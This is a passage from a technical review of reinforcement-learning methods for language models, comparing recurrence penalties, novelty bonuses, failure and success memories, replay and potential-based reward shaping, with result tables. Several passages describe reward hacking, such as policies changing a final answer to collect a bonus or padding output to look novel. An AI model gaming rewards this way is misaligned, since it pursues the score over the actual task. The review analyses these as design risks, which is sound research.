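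The program counts correct answers too, which departs from the definition of a recurrence penalty given earlier. In a group of eight rollouts with seven correct answers, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.38, so a deduction of up to 0.2 weakens the signal without reversing it. But when all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the deduction would be the only signal. Training would then make a correct answer less likely because it is common. To prevent this, the program sets the exploration term to zero in all-correct groups.

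A policy could collect the bonus by keeping its usual reasoning and just writing a different number at the end. As another safeguard, the program masks the answer tokens during the update, so that the gradient passes only through the reasoning. The policy could still get around this by changing the number in its last line of reasoning.

Song and colleagues also add their bonus after GRPO's normalization, whereas MEDS changes the reward before it. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, six of them with 100 earlier copies and two of them new. Normalizing the difference would give the common errors −0.58 and the new ones +1.73, however small the penalty. Adding the bonus afterwards, with a constant of 0.5 and Qwen's multiplier, gives them −0.08 and +0.10, so new errors receive much less encouragement.

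### What counting improved

All versions trained on eight rollouts per question. The test sets were MATH-500, AIME 2024 and 2025, and AMC23, with 32 sampled answers per question. Averaged over the two models and two training sets, the scores in per cent were:

| Method | Best pass@1 | Best pass@32 | Final pass@1 | Final pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.9 | 55.0 | 29.8 | 48.3 |
| Plain bonus | 30.7 | 55.2 | 30.1 | 49.4 |
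| Minus group mean | 31.4 | 54.7 | 31.2 | 49.4 |
| Minus constant | 32.5 | 55.0 | 32.0 | 49.4 |
| Penalty within the batch | 31.8 | 54.9 | 31.5 | 51.0 |

"Best" refers to the best checkpoint during training, and "final" to the last one. The version with a constant had the highest best pass@1 in every setting, beating GRPO by 1.0 to 2.5 points. For Qwen, the gains of 1.0 and 1.6 points were several times the standard deviation between seeds, so they are unlikely to be noise.

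The methods' best pass@32 scores barely differed. On Llama with the DAPO questions, the version with a constant even scored 2.6 points below GRPO. The methods differed most clearly at pass@32 late in training, when GRPO had lost nearly seven points from its peak and the others had lost somewhat less.

With the plain bonus, the policy consistently solved more training questions than with GRPO, but its best test pass@1 was lower than GRPO's in three of the four settings. Subtracting a baseline slightly reduced the training gain and improved the test results. Song and colleagues also trained Llama on 996 questions that the untrained model had failed in all 512 attempts. The counting methods had a larger lead during training on these questions, but no method's test scores improved meaningfully.

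Their explanation is that the UCB bonus is designed for bandit problems, where payoffs are noisy and retrying a bad option can be informative. In maths, one check settles whether an answer is right, so a positive bonus for a wrong answer that has appeared only a few times encourages pointless repeats. They suspect this hurts generalization.

This can't be the whole explanation. Subtracting a constant from the signal of every sampled answer leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. So does subtracting the average of the other answers, because they are independent draws. Apart from the exception for all-correct groups, the three versions therefore push the policy in the same direction on average, but their effects differ within a single batch. On an unsolved question, the plain bonus raises the scores of all eight sampled responses, including those with very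 common answers, while the version that subtracts a constant lowers the scores of the common ones. That may matter with eight samples and large steps, but the experiments don't isolate this effect.

### Repeats in the past and repeats in the batch

The penalty that depends only on the current group, shown in the last row of the table, had the best final pass@32 in three of the four settings. This fits what it penalizes, since a policy that gives eight different answers to a question avoids the penalty completely, and pass@32 also rewards varied answers.

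A count over the whole run does not directly encourage variety within a group. The policy could earn the largest bonus by giving the same answer eight times, if that answer had been rare until then. On unsolved questions, a group of eight contained an average of 4.81 distinct answers under GRPO, 4.86 with the historical count and 5.39 with the batch penalty. With two seeds and standard deviations of about 0.1, the historical count made no detectable difference compared with GRPO. On solved questions, the three methods barely differed.

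The historical count solved more of the training questions than the batch penalty and accumulated more distinct answers over the run. The averages that Song and colleagues report for solved, unsolved and all questions imply that about 30 per cent of questions were unsolved with the batch penalty, compared with 25 per cent with the historical count and 24 per cent under GRPO. One reason may be that a policy can escape the batch penalty by repeating the same set of wrong answers on every pass. Song and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary, but their tables include no run that combines them.

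According to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), GRPO gives too little weight to batch penalties that form part of the reward, because they compare pairs of rollouts. When two rollouts repeat each other, both lose reward, but the update for each omits the loss it causes the other. With eight rollouts, the penalty has only 43 per cent of its proper weight. A larger coefficient can correct this. Counts from earlier passes don't have this problem, because the current rollouts cannot change them.

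Answer frequency can also adjust the reward for success. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, divide each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. This helps in tasks such as molecule design, which have several good outcomes, because a rare success earns more than a common one. But a wrong answer with a reward of 0 stays at 0 however often it recurs. On a maths question with one right answer, the method changes nothing because GRPO's normalization cancels the larger reward.

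Rewarding novelty within a batch may also be unnecessary if the policy is already varied. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave a document-searching agent an extra reward of 0.1 for retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other rollout in the batch had retrieved. The untrained agent already used 40 to 45 different query sequences per problem, and the agent trained without the bonus improved more. However, a hardware conflict stopped the run with the bonus at step 700 of 1,000.

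### The case for pooling by answer

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for counting answers instead of whole responses. They treat each possible reasoning trace as one option in a bandit problem. The $K$ traces lead to $m$ final answers, with $m$ far smaller than $K$, and the reward depends only on the answer. *Regret* is the total reward a learner loses over $T$ attempts by not choosing the best trace every time.

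Knowing that the payoff depends on the answer doesn't help by itself. Suppose that $s_\star$ of the $K$ traces lead to the right answer, at random positions, and that trying one trace reveals nothing about the others. Any learner then needs on the order of $K/s_\star$ attempts to find a right one, and regret is at least of order

$$\min\{T,\ K/s_\star\}.$$

If only one trace works, this becomes $\min\{T, K\}$, which is as bad as having no answers to group by.

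The result changes if the learner can generalize. Assume that after seeing an answer once, it can recognize every trace that leads there, and can choose or avoid them all. It then sees every answer within $m$ attempts, and a UCB rule over answers keeps regret to

$$O\!\left(\sqrt{mT\log T}\right).$$

The formula no longer includes the number of traces. This supports counting final answers, because a learner that generalizes this way needs no separate information about each trace.

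Generalization isn't needed if every answer has equally many traces. Random search would then find 50 answers in fewer than 250 attempts on average. The hard case is a right answer that few traces reach, and there partial generalization helps only in proportion. Let $p_\star$ be the share of traces that lead to the right answer, and $\bar\rho$ the share of all traces that the learner can rule out after seeing every wrong answer. The expected number of attempts before the first success is at most

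$$\frac{1-\bar\rho}{p_\star} + m - 1.$$

Song and colleagues leave out the $m-1$ term, which accounts for the first time the learner reaches each wrong answer. Leaving it out implies that a learner with perfect generalization would succeed on its first attempt, but their regret bound has the same order either way. If one trace in 100,000 works, ruling out 90 per cent of the traces that lead to each wrong answer cuts the search from about 100,000 attempts to about 10,000, and ruling out 99 per cent cuts it to about 1,000.

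This assumption is demanding for a neural network. After an update on one derivation of 1342, the policy would have to become less likely to reach 1342 by any route while remaining able to reach 1344. But updates spread through shared features, and a nearly correct derivation of 1342 may share more features with a correct solution than with other derivations of 1342. Generalization also does harm when a loss of diversity spreads from solved questions to unsolved ones.

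The theorem doesn't justify the particular bonus either. Its $\sqrt{T}$ term accounts for repeated tries at noisy options, which Song and colleagues themselves consider unnecessary in maths. With a reliable checker, the tries that matter are those needed to find the first right answer.

### When answers never repeat

A proof or a long program rarely appears twice in the same form, so almost every count would stay at one and almost every response would get the same bonus. The agents that Yang and colleagues train produce no short final answer to count. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) surveys other ways to estimate novelty, including from text embeddings and the model's hidden states.

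*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates a state's visit count with a *coin-flipping network*. Each time a state occurs, the program draws 20 random values, each +1 or −1, and trains the network to predict them from the state. Because the values are random, the network's best prediction for each is its average over all visits to that state. After one visit, the averages are the 20 values drawn, so their mean square is 1. After four visits, positive and negative values partly cancel, and the mean square is about 1/4. After $n$ visits it is about $1/n$, so its square root approximates the $1/\sqrt n$ bonus from an exact count. Similar states get similar outputs, which lets them share a count.

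MERCI applies this to each token's hidden state, taken from a second copy of the language model. It keeps the least familiar stretches of each response, averages their scores and compares that average with those of the other responses in the group. Responses with below-average novelty get no bonus, so MERCI never penalizes a familiar error.

MERCI's novelty bonus also has no effect in groups where every answer is wrong. MERCI limits the bonus to half the size of the ordinary advantage so that novelty doesn't outweigh correctness, and in these groups that advantage is zero. A recurrence penalty can still have an effect there.

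On six maths benchmarks, MERCI raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 40.5 to 42.2 per cent with GRPO and from 42.2 to 44.9 per cent with DAPO. It also improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at writing database queries. But a learned measure of novelty is easier to exploit than an exact count. A policy can look novel by adding needless code, rare characters or meaningless repetition, so MERCI filters these out. Without that filter, average accuracy in the GRPO experiment was 38.9 per cent, lower than the 40.5 per cent with no bonus.

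Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), four of whom also worked on MERCI, tested it again on five competition sets in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*. MERCI raised DAPO's average from 21.6 to 23.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 52.0 to 53.8 per cent for Qwen3-4B. An entropy-based method reached 23.9 and 53.4 per cent, so MERCI's learned counts had no clear advantage over rewarding uncertainty.

### Too coarse and too fine

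A tally of final answers can treat different errors as the same, as with the responses that reached 1342 by different reasoning. It can also treat one error as several. If a policy repeatedly uses the same wrong method but makes a different arithmetic slip each time, the count for each answer stays low.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues call this second problem *count fragmentation*. They studied it in Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of possible continuations and favours branches with few visits. Two branches that express the same idea in different words have separate counts, so the search keeps treating the idea as new. They prove that in a bandit problem where every inferior option has $m$ equivalent copies, separate counts eventually multiply regret by $m$ compared with a shared count.

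This theorem and Song and colleagues' theorem both favour pooling, but they assume the right groups are known. Grouping by payoff alone would put all wrong answers in one group and give them the same penalty. So neither theorem can show whether a training program should pool errors by answer or by reasoning.

Learned counts don't yet offer a precise middle way. In tests by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, the closeness of two branches' learned counts correlated only weakly with the similarity of their text embeddings (0.25 to 0.36). Training the counter 16 times on one branch raised the counts of branches with the same reasoning by 5.5 per cent and lowered those of branches with different reasoning by 3.2 per cent. The effect is in the right direction, but a true shared count would have risen far more.

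Liu and colleagues criticize answer counts for not tracking reasoning closely enough, but they did not include an answer count among their baselines. Their one-cluster control cannot stand in for one because it merges different answers as well as different reasoning. The published gains do not show which method is better, because the two teams used different models and baselines. An answer count needs no clustering settings and has an exact rule for when two answers are the same, whereas MEDS's clusters matched a judge's error categories only slightly better than a trivial guess. On questions whose wrong answers recur, clustering would have to outperform an answer count to justify its added complexity.

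## Should old failures be forgotten, and should successes have a say?

Agents on long tasks rarely end with a short answer that a program could count, and their failed attempts usually contain many sensible steps. PEARL, a method by Yang and colleagues, therefore stores single decisions instead of whole rollouts. It deletes them after 25 updates and does not penalize decisions that also recur in successful rollouts. In the experiments so far, the benefit seems to depend on this exemption. The evidence for deleting old decisions is weaker, because the run meant to test it hardly used the memory.

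### From two branches to a larger penalty

PEARL runs on top of ARPO, a relative of GRPO for agents. ARPO saves the agent's state partway through a rollout, at a point where the model's uncertainty changes, and samples a second continuation from there. Each update covers eight tasks with 16 rollouts each. PEARL then adds these steps:

1. The program looks for two continuations that start from the same saved state but earn different rewards. It skips pairs with equal rewards.
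2. It finds the first token at which the two continuations differ.
3. It records a signature of the token that each continuation chose, made from layer scores much as in MEDS.
4. It puts the signature from the lower-reward continuation in a failure bank and the other in a success bank, and deletes entries more than 25 updates old.
5. Every ten updates, it clusters each bank separately with HDBSCAN.
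6. It discards any failure cluster whose centre falls inside a success cluster.
7. When a new lower-reward decision matches one of the remaining failure clusters, it multiplies the negative advantages from the differing token to the end of that action by $e^{\rho}$. Here $\rho$ is the cluster's share of all entries in the remaining failure clusters.

Suppose three failure clusters remain, with 30, 15 and 5 entries. Their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so their multipliers are 1.82, 1.35 and 1.11. If only one cluster remains, its share is 1 and its multiplier is 2.72, whether it holds ten entries or a thousand. So the penalty depends on how common an error is relative to the other remembered errors, and it cannot exceed 2.72 times the ordinary penalty.

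PEARL changes the advantages after normalization and leaves positive ones unchanged. It therefore can't give a new error a positive advantage for being new, as MEDS can when every response in a group is wrong. But when rewards are pass or fail, two continuations can differ in reward only if one of them succeeds, so PEARL does nothing on a task that the policy always fails.

Another weakness is that the first token that differs between two texts may not be where the agent goes wrong. The training runs sample with a lot of randomness, so two continuations can first differ in a choice of words and then succeed or fail because of something many steps later. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a single pair does not prove that the decision caused the failure. They rely on recurrence and on the success bank to filter out harmless differences.

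### Results over three seeds

Yang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on AppWorld and ALFWorld, the app-control and household benchmarks described earlier. AppWorld has a Normal set of tasks and a harder Challenge set. One of the baselines, GiGPO, groups steps by state to reward them individually. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the success rate, in per cent, over three training seeds. The ALFWorld figures average its two test sets.

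| Model and test | GRPO | ARPO | GiGPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, AppWorld Normal | 52.38 ± 0.79 | 53.37 ± 2.18 | 44.84 ± 4.76 | 57.04 ± 0.69 |
| 4B, AppWorld Challenge | 24.38 ± 0.16 | 29.02 ± 2.56 | 24.02 ± 0.52 | 30.18 ± 0.84 |
| 4B, ALFWorld | 94.6 ± 4.2 | 93.7 ± 0.2 | 95.2 ± 2.7 | 97.9 ± 0.5 |
| 8B, AppWorld Normal | 43.95 ± 0.10 | 50.60 ± 1.98 | 45.24 ± 4.37 | 55.16 ± 1.98 |
| 8B, AppWorld Challenge | 20.26 ± 2.84 | 23.70 ± 3.96 | 17.91 ± 0.08 | 25.10 ± 1.76 |
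| 8B, ALFWorld | 95.6 ± 1.5 | 95.4 ± 0.2 | 97.9 ± 0.4 | 97.1 ± 1.6 |

PEARL beat ARPO in all six comparisons. The gains on AppWorld Normal, 3.67 and 4.56 points, are each nearly three times their standard error, which is fairly good evidence, though the errors are only rough estimates from three seeds. The evidence is stronger for the smaller model's gain on ALFWorld. On the Challenge tasks, the gains of 1.16 and 1.40 points are smaller than their standard errors, so they could easily be due to chance.

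GiGPO scored highest on ALFWorld with the 8B model, by 0.8 points. That gap is also within the noise, and every method scored above 94 per cent, which left little room to improve. GiGPO keeps no memory across updates, so a top score on this benchmark did not require one.

### Failures alone did not help

The ablations are less reliable than the main results because each comes from a single run. All of them use the 4B model on AppWorld:

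| Version | Normal | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Full PEARL | 57.74 | 31.02 |
| No success filter | 52.58 | 27.98 |
| Same penalties at random positions | 49.17 | 25.37 |
| Unlimited memory | 50.00 | 26.38 |
| Extra weight on successes only, no filter | 44.64 | 25.42 |
| Extra weight on both, no filter | 47.02 | 24.78 |
| ARPO, mean of three seeds | 53.37 | 29.02 |

Without the success filter, the method still located decisions, clustered them and penalized the recurring ones, but it scored slightly below plain ARPO. Taken at face value, this result means that a memory of failures alone added nothing, and that the whole gain came from using successes to remove some of the stored failures.

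Some of these gaps may be noise. The run with unlimited memory applied the extra penalty in only 3 of its 400 updates, so it was in effect a fourth ARPO run, yet it scored 3.4 points below the mean of the other three on Normal tasks. A difference of that size from ARPO could therefore be noise. The drop of 5.2 points from removing the filter is larger, but a single pair of runs can't establish it firmly.

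Two of the versions that Yang and colleagues tested have identical scores, 47.02 and 24.78. One puts extra weight on both failures and successes. The other clusters the network's hidden state after the first differing token, and its scores are calculated from the differences the paper reports. The match may be a coincidence, or one result may be a copying error.

A task from AppWorld shows why failures need to be checked against successes. The agent has to reject payment requests from the user's friends and roommates. In both a successful and a failed rollout, it began by looking up the specification of the API (the programming interface) that lists the user's contacts by relationship, a sensible way to identify those people. In the successful rollout, it then collected all the matching requests before rejecting any, and rejected all 14. In the failed one, it rejected requests while still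 paging through the list and missed one, probably because the list shifted as requests disappeared from it.

The same lookup appeared in a task about siblings. The successful agent checked both the senders and the receivers of payments and liked all eight transactions that involved a sibling, while the failed agent checked only the senders and liked two. In both tasks the mistake came after the lookup, but the failure bank had formed a cluster around the lookup. A similar cluster had formed in the success bank, so PEARL discarded the failure cluster, which would otherwise have discouraged the agent from reading documentation during training.

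Steps like this are common in failed rollouts because they are common in all rollouts. In *TAPO*, Dong, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between failed and successful rollouts for agents that use search tools to answer questions about images. At a moderate similarity threshold, more than half of the tool calls in failed rollouts matched a call in a successful rollout for the same question. The figure partly reflects how they count matches, since an image search takes no parameters and so matches every other image search for the same question.

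TAPO uses only the current group and has no long-term memory. If a call in a failed rollout matches calls in successful ones, the program reduces its penalty:

$$A \leftarrow \min\bigl(A + \beta \cdot s \cdot u \cdot A^{+},\ 0\bigr).$$

Here $s$ is the similarity of the match, $u$ the share of successful rollouts that contain the call, $A^{+}$ their average advantage, and $\beta$ a constant. Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. With $\beta = 0.25$, a call in a failed rollout gets an advantage of −0.14 if it also appears in both successes, and −0.36 if it appears in only one. The minimum with zero ensures no call in a failed rollout gets a positive advantage.

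With a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 56.3 to 59.6 per cent over GRPO, and by nearly 3 points over each of two other base algorithms. When Dong and colleagues left out the share $u$ (with $\beta = 1$), accuracy dropped from 59.7 to 55.0, below plain GRPO. This suggests that a match with one lucky success is poor evidence that a step is useful. They also observed that agents trained with plain GRPO made fewer tool calls as training went on, as one would expect if training keeps penalizing useful calls in failed rollouts.

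PEARL's filter can also make mistakes. It only works if similar successes are frequent enough to form a cluster, which takes at least ten entries. In ALFWorld, PEARL kept a cluster of failures in which the agent tried to examine a desk lamp when that command was unavailable. The command was an error, but PEARL kept the cluster only because there was no success cluster to remove it, and it would have kept a cluster around a harmless step for the same reason.

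A filter based on final outcomes can also make the opposite mistake, because it tends not to penalize errors that the agent recovers from. In AppWorld, PEARL correctly kept a cluster of calls that requested the user's alarms without first logging in. If the policy learned to log in after the refusal and then finish the task, the premature call would start to appear in successes, and the filter could stop penalizing it.

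### What the random-position control leaves open

The control with random positions kept PEARL's memory, filter and penalty size. But instead of penalizing the tokens at the point of difference, it penalized the same number of tokens chosen at random from the actions in the same failed rollout. It scored 49.17 on Normal tasks, 8.6 points below the full method and 4.2 below ARPO's mean. The position of the penalty within a rollout therefore seems to matter, and penalizing arbitrary steps may do harm.

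Both versions used the same memory to decide which rollouts to penalize and how heavily, so comparing them doesn't isolate the value of the memory. It might be enough to penalize the differing action in every unequal pair, without checking whether the error had occurred before. A fairer test of the memory would apply the same number of extra penalties where randomly chosen pairs differ, but Yang and colleagues do not report such a run.

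### Does a memory need to forget?

Success on Normal tasks was 57.74 per cent with a memory of 25 updates and 50.00 per cent with unlimited memory, but this is not a strong case for forgetting. The short memory triggered extra penalties in 88 of 400 updates and the unlimited memory in only 3, so outdated penalties cannot explain the lower score with unlimited memory.

Snapshots of the unlimited memory suggest why it stopped working:

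| Update | Failure entries | Failure clusters removed by the filter | Failure clusters kept | Entries in kept clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 297 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 716 | 2 | 1 | 19 |
| 300 | 1,106 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | 1,368 | 1 | 1 | 1,200 |

At updates 100 and 300, the filter removed every failure cluster. At update 400, one cluster contained 88 per cent of all failure entries, so it probably covered many different decisions. It could produce a penalty only if a new decision matched it.

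At the rate this run collected failures, a 25-update memory would hold roughly 65 to 105 of them. Yang and colleagues used the same clustering settings for that memory as for one with more than a thousand entries, so the result may reflect those settings more than the age of the entries. A better test would find clusters within each 25-update window, as PEARL does now, but keep the old clusters and continue matching new decisions against them. Trying windows of 50 and 100 updates would also help.

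Whether an old failure goes out of date depends on what the program has stored. The answer 1342 to the problem about 2022 is wrong at every stage of training, so the stored copies stay correct, and they have no effect while the policy doesn't give that answer. A signature made from the network's internal scores can go out of date, because training changes the network and the same error may later produce different numbers. The value of an agent's decision can also change, since a step that used to lead to failure because the policy always got the next one wrong becomes useful once the policy has learned what to do next.

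How long to keep old failures also depends on how soon the same situation returns. In PEARL's pooled memory, a similar decision can come up within a few updates. In MEDS, a problem returns only once per pass, which took between 20 and 33 steps in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. A 25-update limit could delete a problem's errors just before the problem came up again, so a limit counted in passes would suit MEDS better.

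### A memory that lasts one episode

The shortest useful memory is a single episode, as in the penalty that Dupty and colleagues test in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*. It deducts a fixed amount whenever the text of an observation exactly matches an earlier one in the episode. In ALFWorld, every invalid action produces the message "Nothing happens." The first invalid action in an episode therefore receives no penalty, and each later one receives the same deduction, even if it is a different action.

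To isolate the effect, they trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 steps with the same random seed, one with the deduction and one without. Each then played 128 episodes in familiar scenes and 128 in new ones:

| | Familiar scenes, no penalty | Familiar scenes, penalty | New scenes, no penalty | New scenes, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with a repeated observation | 59.3% | 37.0% | 61.8% | 36.6% |
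| Invalid actions after the first, per episode | 9.87 | 4.65 | 10.12 | 5.09 |
| Target object found | 76.6% | 87.5% | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Task success | 39.1% | 57.8% | 34.4% | 52.3% |

The gain in success of 18 to 19 points is too large to be explained by the choice of test episodes. But it comes from only one training run per setting, and success varies a lot between runs at such an early stage.

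A deduction of one fortieth of the reward for success worked, while one hundredth made no difference and one tenth destabilized training. The number of repeated observations may explain why the larger deduction caused trouble. Around training step 25, the agent without the penalty took about 47 steps per episode, and about 33 of them produced a repeated observation. At one fortieth each, the deductions for those repeats would total about 0.8 of the reward for success. At one tenth each, they would total 3.3 times that reward, so avoiding repeats would matter far more than finishing the task.

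Dupty and colleagues compared the penalized agent from the longer run, of 300 steps, with a GiGPO agent that they trained themselves. Over 128 episodes in familiar scenes, the GiGPO agent took 37 invalid actions and the penalized agent 41. But the GiGPO agent had more repeat failures within an episode (26 against 23), and it retried exactly the same failed action more often (19 times against 10). The penalized agent had more first failures (18 against 11). These numbers are small, but they are consistent with the design, which penalizes only repeat failures. What the agent learns can still carry over to later episodes, because the penalties change the network's weights. However, the program's memory lasts only one episode, so it never increases the penalty for an error that the agent makes once in every episode. The same limit held back the short-memory agent in the unchanging corridors of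 Henaff and colleagues.

Reducing repeats does not always raise the success rate. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repeat a tool call and get the same result. In its main setting, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model solved programming-style tasks while a summary replaced older parts of its history. The model made such repeats in 57.3 per cent of tasks. Training with a penalty on each one cut this to 15.0 per cent, but the success rate barely changed, from 25.1 to 24.7 per cent.

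Their preferred method uses no penalty. It pairs a repeated call with the first non-repeating action the agent took later in the same rollout, and trains the model to prefer the later action. This cut the share of tasks with repeats to 6.1 per cent, and the success rate was 25.9 per cent. On a model four times as large, the same method raised success from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. One possible reason for the difference is that a smaller model may stop looping but still not know what to do instead.

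Chen and colleagues also show why the program should compare results as well as actions. Before training, 29.9 per cent of the agent's repeated calls returned new information, for example when it checked something that had changed. A penalty based only on repeated actions would discourage these calls too. *PokeRL* (2026), which trains an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red, allows for necessary repetition in a different way. The agent can stand on the same map tile three times in an episode without penalty. After that, it receives a small penalty, which grows after the fifth visit.

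### Storing successes to replay them

The reverse design stores correct answers and trains on them again, because ordinary training can lose a correct method by chance. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated a policy with two equally good ways of solving a problem. The simulation drew 8, 16 or 32 samples per step, so one method would sometimes appear more often by luck, gain probability and then appear more often still. In 92.4 per cent of 900 runs, one method became so rare that the samples from a step contained fewer than one example of it on average. Only 2.6 per cent of those methods recovered within the next 200 steps.

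Their remedy, TAR, builds its memory before training starts. It samples 128 answers to each problem from the untrained model, discards the wrong ones and keeps up to three that differ as much as possible. During training, the program compares the probability of each stored answer with its original value. If $b$ is the average drop in the log-probability of its tokens, the replay has weight

$$\max(1 - e^{-b},\ 0).$$

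A stored answer has a weight of 0.1 if its tokens have become 10 per cent less likely on average, and 0.5 if they have become half as likely. An answer that has kept or gained probability has a weight of zero. The program applies the same rule to single tokens, so it mainly repairs the parts of the answer that training has suppressed.

On six maths benchmarks, TAR raised the average pass@1 of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 37.9 with GRPO to 41.2, and its pass@8 from 60.2 to 61.1. Half of the pass@1 gain comes from solving four more problems on AMC23, which has only 40. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, pass@1 hardly changed and pass@8 rose from 45.4 to 46.9. Constantly replaying the same answers without weighting gave the larger model a pass@1 of 37.6 and a pass@8 of 59.3, slightly worse than GRPO. The policy then stayed too close to the untrained model to learn much.

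TAR cannot protect a method that the model discovers only during training. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) stores such methods in a memory. It uses tasks with several distinct correct solutions, such as colouring a graph, and a checker that identifies which solution the model found. The memory keeps one example of each solution and replays them all equally often, regardless of how many times the policy has found each one. Over five seeds and three model sizes, this improved both accuracy and the variety of correct solutions. This approach requires a checker that can tell solutions apart, which most maths datasets lack.

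Old successes also seem worth keeping when variety isn't the goal. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) collected the successful rollouts from a GRPO run and used them as ordinary training examples for fresh copies of the model. They trained one copy on the rollouts in the order the run produced them and another on the same rollouts shuffled. In all six combinations of model and task, the copy trained in the original order lost more of the success it had gained during training. On competition maths with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, pass@64 was 51.9 per cent with the original order and 59.4 per cent with the shuffled order.

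In all six cases, mixing earlier successes back into the ordered data reduced the losses and raised pass@64 by 0.7 to 7.2 points. Pass@1 fell in three of them. When Shen and colleagues added replay to reinforcement learning itself, final pass@1 was similar or higher and the models solved a wider range of problems.

These results seem to conflict with PEARL's, where extra weight on successes lowered the score. Adding this weight to the failure penalty also nearly doubled the length of the agent's responses on Normal tasks, from 4,145 to 7,770 tokens. The results probably differ because the methods give weight to different successes. PEARL strengthened decisions that already recurred in recent successful rollouts, which ordinary training was rewarding anyway. TAR gives weight only to answers that the policy is losing, and d'Aliberti and colleagues give common solutions no more weight than rare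 ones.

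## Does the penalty change the best policy, and does training settle?

Standard reward-shaping theory guarantees that some kinds of extra reward leave the best policy unchanged, but a recurrence penalty isn't one of them. If the program penalizes only errors, right answers still earn the most, but the penalty can change which policy is best when no policy solves every problem. Neither MEDS nor PEARL has a proof that training settles. In a simple model, a memory that drops old errors makes the policy swing between two errors indefinitely.

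### Shaping that cancels out

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues show in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015) how extra reward can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. An agent starts in one corner of a 20-by-20 grid and receives a reward for reaching the opposite corner, which ends the episode. To speed up learning, the program also rewards every step right or down, because those steps lead towards the goal. The agent gets worse with time because it learns to step right, step back and step right again, collecting the extra reward for as long as it stays away from the goal.

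Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a form of shaping without this flaw. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and the program pays the agent for the change in potential when it moves from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

A reward is multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$, which is at most 1, for each step of delay. If $\gamma$ is 1 and the potential rises by 1 with each step towards the goal, each such step adds 1 to the reward and each step back subtracts 1, so going in circles adds nothing in total.

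Over an episode of $N$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\gamma^n\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{n+1})-\Phi(s_n)\bigr] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes because the agent gains each intermediate potential on arrival and loses it on departure. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every policy. If the last state has a potential of zero, the final term disappears, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the last state's potential must also be zero when the program cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps.

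A recurrence penalty changes during training, but that alone would not rule out a guarantee. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, let the potential depend on time:

$$F(s,t,s',t') = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t).$$

Devlin and Kudenko's condition is that the program uses each state's potential from when the agent arrived there. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 1, a state has a potential of 0.4 when the agent enters, and the program raises it to 0.6 before the agent leaves. Entering added 0.4 to the reward, so leaving must subtract 0.4. If it subtracted 0.6, each visit would carry a net penalty of 0.2 and the terms would no longer cancel. Under this condition, an agent can converge even if its extra rewards never do. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrate this with random potentials that never stabilize.

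Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, go further and let the potential depend on anything, including every earlier episode of training. From step $t$ onwards, the shaping then changes the agent's total by

$$\gamma^{N-t}\,\Phi_N - \Phi_t,$$

and the best policy is safe if the expected value of this quantity does not depend on the action at step $t$. One way to meet the condition is to pay the extra rewards as usual and take them all back on the last step, adjusted for discounting. This works only if each extra reward depends on the actions so far and not on later ones, which Forbes and colleagues call being "future-agnostic". In two grid worlds, their conversions kept the agent from settling on an inferior policy, and some of them sped up training.

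### Why the guarantee does not cover a finished answer

For a language model, the state is the text so far and each token is an action. A recurrence penalty $p(y)$ is applied when response $y$ is complete. It could count as a change in potential only if the finished response had a potential of $-p(y)$, but the guarantee requires that potential to be zero. With zero potential at the end and no discounting, the shaping adds up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every response to the prompt $s_0$. GRPO would subtract this constant as part of the group's mean, so the shaping would have no effect on training.

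The conversion by Forbes and colleagues doesn't help either. The penalty arrives on the last step, when the conversion also has to cancel it, so no penalty remains. GRPO actually applies a response's advantage to all of its tokens, but this makes the penalty on an early token depend on what the policy writes later, so the penalty is not future-agnostic.

Any penalty that makes one response to a prompt less attractive than another will have this problem. Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to turn arbitrary extra rewards into changing potentials by training a second value estimate alongside the main one. According to Forbes and colleagues, Behboudian and others later proved that this method preserves the best choice only for the first action of an episode. Behboudian's team instead gradually reduces the extra reward to zero during training. A recurrence penalty could fade the same way, but the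 final stage of training would then have no protection against old errors coming back.

### What keeps right answers on top

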